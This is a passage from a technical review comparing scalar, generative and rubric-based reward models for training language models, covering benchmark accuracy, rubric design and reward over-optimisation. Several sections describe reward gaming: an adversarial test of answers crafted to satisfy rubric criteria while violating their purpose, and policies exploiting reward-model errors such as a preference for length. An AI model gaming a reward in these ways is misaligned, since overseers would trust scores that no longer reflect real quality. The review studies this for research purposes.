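In a second experiment on UltraFeedback, a different model wrote the reasoning for the filtered judge in the first round, and the judge wrote its own in the next two.

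| Source of first-round reasoning | RewardBench, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself (Llama 3.1 8B) | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.1% | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 75.6% | 78.3% |

The GPT-4 row supports the idea that a judge should train on its own reasoning. Accuracy started low and recovered once the judge wrote its own reasoning, whereas a judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning throughout reached only 70.5%. But in the row for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy fell by 14 points over the two rounds in which the judge used its own reasoning. Mahan and colleagues describe this only as somewhat worse generalisation and don't explain it.

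Training on a model's own reasoning isn't sufficient either. The filtered judge was trained only on its own reasoning, and it scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than without training. The contrastive judge gained 6 points because it also learned from its incorrect judgments. The best-supported conclusion is that reasoning helps on unfamiliar data when training rewards it for reaching the right verdict and contrasts it with the judge's own failures. Training a judge to imitate good-looking arguments can make it worse in ways that tests on familiar data don't reveal.

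### A verdict without reasoning

The verdict-only judge beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench after training on either dataset, though neither model reasons. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, found the same pattern when they trained both kinds of model on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The verdict-only judge was more accurate on RewardBench, by about 6 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, although the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on 1,000 held-out pairs. *RRC* (2026) compares both kinds of model, trained from a 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same labels, and reports a large advantage for the generative model in ranking answers. Most of that advantage disappeared when the probability of the verdict token served as the reward in training.

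The loss function can't explain the difference, because it is nearly the same. Write Z_A and Z_B for the raw scores, or logits, that the language model gives to the tokens "A" and "B". If only these two tokens matter, the verdict-only loss for a pair that A won is

−ln[e^(Z_A) / (e^(Z_A) + e^(Z_B))] = −ln σ(Z_A − Z_B),

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of rewards. The two models differ in how they produce the numbers. A Bradley-Terry model computes each reward from one answer alone, while both logits here depend on the prompt and both answers together. The verdict-only judge also keeps the original output layer, so it doesn't start from a random scalar head.

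Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the generative task generalises better because it is harder. In their view, reading an instruction and two answers in one sequence gives the model noisier input, which makes the training pairs harder to overfit. They did not test this explanation separately. Razin and colleagues found that judges that read one answer and give the probability of "Yes" behave much like Bradley-Terry models under distribution shift, so reading both answers may explain part of the benefit. But PairRM also reads both answers, and the verdict-only judge still beat it on RewardBench.

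Their full method, GRAM, beat the ordinary verdict-only judge by another 5 points on RewardBench. It adds a first stage in which the model learns to write both answers to a prompt, which needs no preference labels. It also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If the smoothing factor is ε and d = Z_A − Z_B, the loss becomes

−ln σ(d) + εd.

The second term penalises large gaps. The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1 − ε, so with GRAM's ε of 0.1, training stops widening the gap at about 2.2. Such a limit would have contained the damage from further training in the earlier toy case. Label smoothing was important for GRAM's accuracy, but softening the labels did not consistently help the Bradley-Terry models that Yang and colleagues trained.

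### A larger comparison, which depends on the base model

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) ran the largest test on human labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared answers to about 40,000 prompts covering general topics, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The team then trained both kinds of reward model on these labels and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which differ from the training data in prompts and labelling.

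The team started the Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning to train the generative models, which write an analysis before judging. Their first attempts to train one from the same Llama failed, so they switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that Nvidia had derived from that Llama and trained further on reasoning tasks. An appendix gives the failed version's results, so the two methods can be compared from the same starting model.

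| Reward model | Base model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Llama 70B | 73.6% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 91.4% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Generative | Llama 70B | 66.7% | 70.8% | 61.0% | 91.4% | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Generative | Nemotron 49B | 73.7% | 91.4% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

When both are trained from the same base model, the Bradley-Terry model beats the generative judge by 6 points on RM-Bench and by more than 15 on JudgeBench. Switching the generative judge's base model to Nemotron raises its score by 10 points on RM-Bench and 22 on JudgeBench. These gains are far larger than its final lead over the Bradley-Terry model, so the lead can't be credited to generative judging alone. The comparison lacks a Bradley-Terry model built on Nemotron, which might also have benefited from Nemotron's extra training on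 reasoning.

The generative judge's advantage is also limited to some subjects. It leads by about 9 points in both mathematics and code, where working through the problem can expose an error, but ties with the Bradley-Terry model on chat and safety. With only the multilingual labels, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on chat, at 86.2% against the generative judge's 77.2%.

Other details of the setup favour the generative judge. It learned from both the comparisons and ratings of each answer's helpfulness, with a penalty proportional to the gap between its predicted ratings and the annotators', while the Bradley-Terry model learned only from the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry models also did better when trained on selected parts of the data than on all of it. If each method uses the part that suits it best, the generative judge's lead shrinks to 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench.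 Averaging the generative judge's scores over 32 analyses adds another 1 to 4 points.

Training on all the labels took 30 hours on a node of eight H100 processors for the Bradley-Terry model and 3,264 hours for the generative one. The generative model also uses over 100 times as much computation per judgment, before any averaging. Wang, Zeng and colleagues therefore consider generative models much less practical for reinforcement learning.

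Mahan and colleagues got good results from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, so a judge doesn't always need a specialised reasoning model as its base. But they trained with DPO on contrasting judgments, while the Nvidia team used GRPO with a reward for accurate ratings. Nobody has run both methods on the same base model and labels.

### Does size favour one kind?

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Bradley-Terry models are better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improve little up to 70 billion, while generative ones improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The paper used six recently released benchmarks, chosen to reduce the chance that the base models had already seen them. If this trend is general, matched comparisons of small models understate what generative judges can do. Size alone does not ensure that a generative judge does better,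 since in the HelpSteer3 comparison a 70-billion-parameter one lost to a Bradley-Terry model and a 49-billion-parameter one with better reasoning won.

*RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can handle different people's preferences, gives less support to large judges. The best Bradley-Terry model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, had a pairwise accuracy of 69.97%. The best generative judge, an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that read all the candidate answers together, had 69.77%. Both picked the best answer from a set about 49% of the time. But the Bradley-Terry model scored 58% on ranking consistency, compared with 16% for the judge.

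The comparison is unmatched because the smaller model had trained on 26 million selected preference pairs and the judge on none of them. It still shows that a well-trained Bradley-Terry model can keep up with a judge almost 30 times its size on a difficult test. It also suggests that the judge's weakness comes partly from how it turns an assessment into a ranking, which using a larger model doesn't necessarily fix.

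### Reasoning followed by a scalar score

A reward model can also write its reasoning as text and then give a score from a scalar head. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this against both usual designs, using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the same 43,000 training examples. The prompt has the judge list its evaluation criteria before it grades, which makes it slightly closer to a rubric-based judge.

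On familiar data, the scalar model scored a Kendall's τ of 0.673 and the generative one 0.588. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so if there are no ties, the models put about 84% and 79% of pairs in the right order. The scalar model led on all five datasets in the mixture, and by the most on safety, where it scored 0.929 and the generative model 0.758.

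Part of the generative model's deficit seems to come from writing the score as text. When Lee and colleagues gave a scalar model the judge's reasoning as context, it ranked answers markedly better than the judge's written scores did. A score such as 7.5 out of 10 can't express small differences well, while a scalar head can output any number and learns directly from the size of the gap.

The paper's own model, LatentRM, trains reasoning and scoring together. One copy of the language model writes the reasoning, and another copy with a scalar head uses it to score the answers. The scoring copy trains on the usual ranking loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two answers. The reasoning copy's reward is the log-probability that the scoring copy then gives to the correct ranking, so training favours reasoning that improves the scoring, however persuasive it sounds. This avoids the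 weakness of the after-the-fact judge, which learned to reproduce justifications whether or not they led to better verdicts.

LatentRM scored 0.712 on in-distribution data, and it also beat the scalar and generative models on out-of-distribution benchmarks. On safety, however, it scored 0.850, below the plain scalar model. This suggests that whether a model can reason before judging matters more than whether it outputs a number or a written verdict.

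However, a more accurate judge isn't necessarily a better reward for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered directly reached a peak rating of 961 from a gold judge, compared with 803 for policies trained against one that reasoned first.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) separately tested the effects of answers from newer models and questions the judge hasn't seen, both of which every deployed judge will meet. They did not train a Bradley-Terry model, so the study measures how much worse generative judges perform under these changes but can't show whether they decline less than Bradley-Terry models.

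The team used about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. They sampled solutions from older language models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style. GPT-4o generated the reasoning used for training. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution when the pair was shown in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

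The table shows results on unseen questions for the training recipe that combined imitation of correct judgments with DPO.

| Judge | Older answers, untrained | Older answers, trained on older | Newer answers, untrained | Newer answers, trained on older | Newer answers, trained on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% | 56.7% | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
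| Mistral 24B | 40.8% | 71.4% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All the judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points across the study's three recipes. Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise, but the untrained judges also dropped by 3 to 5 points, even though they had not been trained on the older answers. Much of the raw drop therefore comes from the newer pairs being harder, probably because stronger models make less obvious mistakes.

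The transfer gap is a better measure. When tested on newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 4 to 8 points with this recipe, and by as little as 0.3 points with imitation alone. That is similar to the typical gap for Bradley-Terry models between datasets, although the scoring is stricter here. Training on older answers still raised accuracy on newer ones by 24 to 28 points compared with no training.

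Unseen questions reduced accuracy more. The team sampled new solutions to training questions and compared accuracy on these with accuracy on new questions. For judges trained and tested on newer answers, accuracy was lower on the new questions by 5.9 points for Llama, 6.4 for Ministral and 10.2 for the larger Mistral. The untrained judges' accuracy differed by less than 1 point between the two sets, so the new questions weren't harder. Apparently the trained judges had memorised something about particular questions, perhaps the correct final answers, and the largest had memorised the most.

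Both drops were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across 14 fields. They were at most 1.8 points on newer answers and 4.5 points on unseen questions. All these judges were trained on GPT-4o's reasoning instead of their own. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained only on reasoning from GPT-4, an earlier model, generalised worse than one trained on its own reasoning, so these judges might also have had smaller drops if trained on their own.

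Retraining an out-of-date judge from the base model improved its accuracy on newer answers more than continuing to train it did. Retraining with DPO on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points for the three judges, while continued training on the newer answers raised it by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points. Singh and colleagues describe continued training as a more balanced way to adapt, and it did keep the judges' accuracy on older and newer answers closer together.

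## What do written criteria add, and what do they cost on familiar data?

The simplest way to measure what a rubric adds is to have one judge compare the same pairs of answers with and without it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports this comparison for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, each using rubrics it wrote itself. The test sets were 350 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and about 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives preference accuracy.

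| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, Arena votes | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Refined, weights chosen by the model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
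| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, they lowered both judges' accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

The instructions may explain much of this, since they tell the rubric writer not to answer the question in a criterion and tell the judge to ignore its own knowledge when grading. One JudgeBench question asks which of ten options correctly states whether a court would admit evidence of a student's reputation for dishonesty. The published first draft of its rubric has six criteria about legal reasoning, but none identifies the right option, so an answer could meet all six and still be wrong.

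Ties may also contribute. The rubric method picks an answer only if its score is strictly higher, so accuracy can fall below 50% if ties count as errors. The paper doesn't report how often ties occurred. The rubric also isn't the only difference between the two judges, because the judge without one compares the two answers directly, while the judge with one grades each answer separately.

### What refinement changes

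In the paper's own method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), a language model reads eight sample answers and drafts a rubric. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model replaces or supplements it with two narrower ones, since a criterion that most answers meet can't distinguish between them. RRD then removes criteria that overlap with others, and criteria on which the small Llama 3 8B does better than GPT-4o. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

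The mathematical argument for this treats each criterion as a noisy vote on which answer is better. Let μ be the vector of how strongly each vote tends to favour the better answer, Σ the covariance of the votes' errors, and w the weights. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most

exp[−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw)].

If all m criteria have the same weight, the same strength μ, the same error variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with one another, this becomes

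exp[−(μ²/2σ²) × m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)].

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. At a correlation of 0.3, 7 criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are equivalent to 3.0. Adding more criteria at this correlation can't raise the number above 3.3, so a longer rubric helps only if its criteria measure different things.

RRD also lowers the weight of overlapping criteria, using weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's grades and **1** is a vector of ones. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is independent of both, and all three have the same variance, the first two each get about three quarters of the third's weight. Σ can be estimated from the judge's grades without preference labels. On the Arena votes, these weights beat equal weights by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Llama.

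However, much of GPT-4o's gain on JudgeBench seems to depend on sample answers from another model. The best version of RRD scored 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, and only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. The paper credits the diversity of the samples, but criteria based on Gemini's answers could also give the judge information about the correct solution. With only its own samples, GPT-4o improved by 6.7 points over no rubric, which is a better estimate of what a judge can gain without another model's help.

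Refining a rubric can also make it match the request less well. In one example, a user asks for a sales email for a website-speed service, as short as possible. The first draft of the rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit. The refined rubric has 30 criteria and no word limit. One criterion rewards concise language, but others reward statistics, case studies, a metaphor, search rankings and a description of the process, so an email that met most of them would be long.

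The researchers also used the rubrics to train two policies on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tested the policies on BiGGen Bench, which covers general assistant tasks, and on the hard part of HealthBench. In the table, "ordinary rubrics" are those written after reading sample answers and not refined.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3 4B, BiGGen | Qwen3 4B, HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B, BiGGen | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench |
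|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.9% | 55.9% | 67.0% | 37.1% |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5% | 57.0% | 66.3% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary rubrics | 79.2% | 59.3% | 66.9% | 47.2% |
| RRD with overlap-adjusted weights | 82.8% | 61.7% | 71.1% | 49.3% |

RRD beat ordinary rubrics by 2 to 4 points, and the benefit carried over from general chat to medicine. Both tests grade answers against rubrics, which may favour policies trained with rubrics, and the experiment has no Bradley-Terry reward for comparison. The paper also reports that the training reward rose by about 150% to 160% for Qwen with RRD and by 10% to 20% with earlier rubric methods, but these figures aren't comparable because each method's reward is based on its own rubrics.

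Ordinary rubrics lowered the policies' BiGGen safety scores from 75.9% to 71.1% for Qwen and from 70.1% to 61.0% for Llama, declines that the overall scores don't show. With RRD, the safety scores were 79.5% for Qwen and 70.9% for Llama.

### Criteria written by people

Better criteria could help much more than this. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult answer pairs from existing benchmarks. Two experts independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them into one rubric, usually with four to six yes/no items. The researchers then tested each judge on the same pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric.

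| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, and the gap was about 27 points for most judges. The three judges in this table that scored highest without a rubric gained only 2 to 3 points from writing their own. These judges can apply good criteria but often fail to come up with them.

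The scores without a rubric are low partly because of how the team chose the pairs. In many pairs, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long. The results therefore show how much a good rubric helps on difficult cases and overstate its likely benefit on ordinary ones.

One prompt, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric favours an answer that points out the missing rate and requests it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3% and calculates a result. Model-written rubrics also did badly on the safety pairs, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones, which usually spell out when a model should refuse.

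More computation did not make up for missing criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored 46.8% when 32 sampled rubrics were combined, compared with 48.0% with four. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, far above its best score with its own criteria. Across five ways of generating rubrics, the models found only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human one.

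### Criteria selected to fit preferences

Written criteria can also come from preference data. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracted reusable criteria from 1,000 pairs in each of four datasets, then tested them on up to 3,000 other pairs from the same dataset. To extract the criteria, a language model listed the differences between the two answers in each pair. The method then merged similar differences and kept 20 criteria, favouring those that came up most often.

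Accuracy with these criteria averaged 65.0% across the four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats. It was limited because a criterion can describe a common difference between answers without predicting which one people prefer. For example, many pairs may differ in brevity, but people may prefer the shorter answer only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, average accuracy rose to 68.6%.

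The selected criteria improve on badly chosen ones, but hardly on having none. With the prompt that grades each criterion before the verdict, Kimi K2.5 scored 70.5% both with the selected criteria and without a rubric. Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, did worse with the criteria than without them. Another method, Auto-Rubric, had the highest overall average, 68.7%, although its criteria applied to only 3% of UltraFeedback prompts. Criteria that rarely apply can't contribute much, so most of that accuracy must come from the judge's own assessment of quality.

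A rubric that fits preferences can also still be manipulated. In an adversarial test, a language model tried to write answers that scored well on a criterion while violating its purpose. It succeeded in 46.4% of attempts against the original criteria and 43.2% against the selected ones. Rewriting the original criteria to block such answers lowered the rate to 36.0% but left preference accuracy at 64.9%.

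### Why a scalar model does better on familiar pairs

A Bradley-Terry model trained on a particular group of annotators' choices can learn their preferences, but an off-the-shelf judge cannot. Mahan and colleagues' untrained judge trailed the Bradley-Terry model by about 6 points on UltraFeedback. A rubric would close this gap only if its author knew what the annotators valued, and annotators often reward things that nobody wrote down, which may include a warm opening, a certain length or a familiar layout. The Bradley-Terry model can learn these from the labels.

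A short yes/no rubric also produces many ties. If it has five equally weighted criteria, and each answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, two answers get the same score 32% of the time. If a coin flip settles the ties, accuracy can't exceed 84%, even if every other verdict is right. With 20 such criteria, ties fall to about 16% and the limit rises to 92%. A scalar model almost never gives two different answers the same score.

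When two answers tie on the rubric, a judge that compares them directly doesn't have to choose at random, but it may stop following the rubric. In one *RubricBench* case, both answers to a question about drinking water met every criterion, so the judge chose one for encouraging healthier habits, which the rubric didn't mention.

Weights can also introduce error because someone has to guess how much each criterion matters. If annotators care three times as much about accuracy as about tone or brevity, an answer that meets only the accuracy criterion should beat one that meets only the other two. With equal weights, the accurate answer loses two to one. Judges can also override the intended weights. One judge identified that an answer lacked a complete piece of code the rubric required, but still ranked it higher because of its explanation.

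An analysis by Roy and colleagues helps separate these causes. They had DeepSeek-V3 grade both answers from 0 to 10 on each criterion, then fitted the criterion weights to human or AI preference labels by logistic regression on the differences in grades. This is a small Bradley-Terry model that uses the judge's grades in place of a language model's internal features. The weights no longer have to be guessed, and the finer scale should remove most ties. The table compares the fitted model's accuracy with that of the 8-billion-parameter scalar models that Le and colleagues trained on data from the same sources.

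| Dataset | Source of labels | Selected criteria with fitted weights | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 82.7% | 77% |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 66.9% | 79% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | People | 61.5% | 71–73% (helpfulness only) |

On UltraFeedback, 20 written criteria matched or beat the scalar models. On the two human-labelled datasets, they fell about 10 to 12 points short even with fitted weights, so ties and bad weights can't explain the whole deficit there. Either the criteria leave out things that people care about, or the judge applies them differently from how people would. Both problems should be smaller when the labels come from another language model, as UltraFeedback's do. The two studies used different samples of each dataset, so the comparison is approximate.

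### How much of the lead is worth having?

Some of what the scalar model learns may be useful only on the dataset it was trained on. Preferred answers are far longer in HelpSteer3 than in Anthropic's helpfulness data, so a model that learns to prefer longer answers from HelpSteer3 could do worse on Anthropic's data.

A scalar reward model can outscore a rubric judge on data like its training data and score lower on other data. Suppose a rubric judge picks a winner in 60% of pairs in each of two datasets, is right on 90% of those, and ties on the rest. If coin flips break the ties, the judge scores 54 + 20 = 74% on both datasets. Suppose the scalar model is also right on 90% of the pairs the judge decides, and picks the longer answer in the tied pairs. If annotators in the familiar dataset prefer the longer answer in 75% of the tied pairs, the model scores 54 + 30 = 84%. If annotators in the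 other dataset prefer it in only 40% of them, the model scores 54 + 16 = 70%, 4 points below the judge.

The real results on HelpSteer3 are consistent with the first half of this picture. Le and colleagues' scalar Llama model scored 79.3% after training on HelpSteer3 but 71.3% after training on UltraFeedback. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues report 71.4% on HelpSteer3 for an off-the-shelf Gemini judge with model-written rubrics. The judge scored about 8 points below the model trained on HelpSteer3 and about the same as the one trained on UltraFeedback, although the studies may have used different test pairs.

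Whether those 8 points matter depends on who will use the model and for what. If the annotators represent the intended users, the reward should also measure their unwritten preferences, but those preferences may be a source of error if the model will serve other people or other tasks. SEAM's principle-based labels showed a similar trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Learning to write and apply rubrics

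Training on preference pairs could teach a rubric judge some of what annotators don't write down. Liu and colleagues try this with Rubric-RM, a pair of fine-tuned Qwen3 models, one that writes rubrics and one that applies them.

To make the training data, GPT-4.1 Mini reads a prompt and its answers, ranked by preference. It lists the prompt's explicit requirements as hard rules, then looks for what makes some answers better than others. It has to restate each difference as a general principle, without names or facts from the examples. If the preferred answer cites a dated report, the principle might be to support claims with evidence that readers can check. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then judges the pair with the resulting rubric, and the pair stays in the dataset only if the verdict matches the preference label.

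The first model learns to write these rubrics from the prompt alone, and the second learns to judge the two answers using the rubric. The second model is instructed to start with the most important requirement that it can check objectively. One RewardBench prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other trained judges preferred a longer, more detailed answer that broke the limit, while Rubric-RM rejected it.

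Filtering for agreement removes bad rubrics and wrong labels, but it probably also removes some of the preferences that a rubric judge most needs to learn. If annotators chose an answer for a reason that GPT-4.1 Mini couldn't express, the rubric is more likely to give the wrong verdict, and the pair is then filtered out. The remaining data makes human preferences look easier to write down than they are.

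Training helped considerably. Across ten benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 57.7%, while the trained Rubric-RM averaged 70.1%, or 73.0% with a majority vote over five judgments. More than half of the 12-point gain without voting came from two categories of RewardBench 2, staying on topic and following precise instructions. The average gain on the other eight tests was 7 points.

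Rubric-RM also beat the best comparable 7-billion-parameter judge by 8.4 points, but that judge used an older base model and different training data. The paper doesn't include a Qwen3 judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the criteria and how much from training on preferences.

The untrained Gemini judge gives a cleaner estimate of what the rubrics add. GPT-4.1 Mini's rubrics raised the judge's average from 64.9% to 71.3%, but most of the increase came from the same two RewardBench 2 categories, and the average gain on the other eight tests was 2.3 points. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, where the better answer is usually obvious, the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. This is the clearest example of criteria worsening a judgment that the model could already make.

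### Rubric judges beside scalar models

The accuracy tests in *OpenRubrics* include no scalar models, so the next table adds results from other studies. An asterisk marks a benchmark that resembles or may overlap with a model's training data. The Gemini judge had no preference training for these tests.

| Benchmark | Gemini, no rubric | Gemini, rubric | Rubric-RM 8B | Scalar model and its training data |
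|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 89.6% | 79.6% | 88.2%* | 97.3%* (Gemma 2 9B, UltraFeedback) |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 71.2% | 79.2% | 74.1%* | 58.9% (Gemma 2 9B, UltraFeedback) |
| HelpSteer3 | 70.3% | 71.4% | 67.0%* | 79.3%* (Llama 8B, HelpSteer3); 71.3% (Llama 8B, UltraFeedback) |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.2% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 73.6% (Llama 70B, HelpSteer3) |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 63.4% | 79.6% | 82.2% | 96% (original Skywork 8B) |
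| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.2% | 42.5% | 34.4%* | 43% (original Skywork 8B); 66%* (Skywork-V2 8B) |

Rubric-RM's asterisks reflect its training data, which includes UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, and the Skywork pairs. The first version of the Skywork pairs overlapped with hundreds of RewardBench prompts, and the pairs also contain data from HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. The overlap may be smaller than this suggests, because the paper describes the science-related part of its data as the default training set.

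The rubric judges' RewardBench 2 scores may also come from a harder version of the test. Without a rubric, Gemini scored 13.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A judge that had to prefer the correct answer in three separate pairwise comparisons would score 12.5% by guessing.

With those caveats, the scalar models lead on most rows, including some without an asterisk. The rubric judges lead clearly on hard chat, where the worse answer often looks better. They also did better on *RubricBench*, where the best judge with a self-written rubric in the main comparison scored 58% and three scalar models scored 47% to 50%. Both tests penalise reliance on appearance. But the scalar models in those comparisons are fairly old, and Skywork-Reward-V2's later results on RM-Bench show that better training pairs can largely remove this reliance.

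*OpenRubrics* compares Rubric-RM with scalar models as rewards by using each to choose preference pairs for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy with DPO. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, the policy scored 77.3% before training, 79.5% after training with Rubric-RM, and 76.0% after training with Skywork. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the Skywork policy scored higher on the ordinary measure (55.1% to 52.9%), but the Rubric-RM policy scored higher after a correction for style (53.1% to 50.3%). On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the two were almost equal, at 41.3% for Rubric-RM and 41.5% for Skywork.

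Nobody appears to have trained a Bradley-Terry model and a prompt-specific rubric judge on the same preference pairs and then tested both on another dataset. Mahan and colleagues did this for judges with generic criteria, and *OpenRubrics* has most of the necessary data. A direct test would start both models from the same Qwen3 base, add a generative judge trained without rubrics, and test all three on held-out pairs and on a dataset with different annotators. This would show whether the rubric reduces the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data or whether the judge starts with lower accuracy on familiar data.

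## What happens when a model is trained against each reward?

Training a policy against a reward moves it towards answers that are rare or absent in the pairs used to test that reward. The KL penalty limits how far it goes. If the optimiser succeeds completely, it arrives at the policy

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r the reward and β the size of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.1, that nearly all answers to a prompt get the same reward, and that the reward overrates one kind of answer by 0.5. Training makes that kind e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others. If the starting policy wrote it once in 1,000 samples, the trained policy writes it about once in 8. A test on a few hundred of the starting policy's answers would probably have missed the error.

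### The first measurement of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully. Measuring it normally requires people to grade answers throughout training, which is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller Bradley-Terry models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold reward.

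They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. With either method, the small model's score kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward follows

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

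where a reflects how fast quality improves at first and b how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve takes about 2.7 times the distance of its peak to get back there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

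Random errors alone can't produce such a fall. If a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then choosing high-reward answers partly selects for noise that raises the reward, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. Their example is a learned preference for length, as in the earlier toy case.

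Larger reward models and more preference pairs reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve quality at a given distance. In theory, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model as the policy changes works better. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b d ln k to the final quality.

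The gold reward was a reward model with the same architecture as the small ones, so the experiment does not measure errors that the gold and small models share. It also does not measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Errors among the best answers do the most damage

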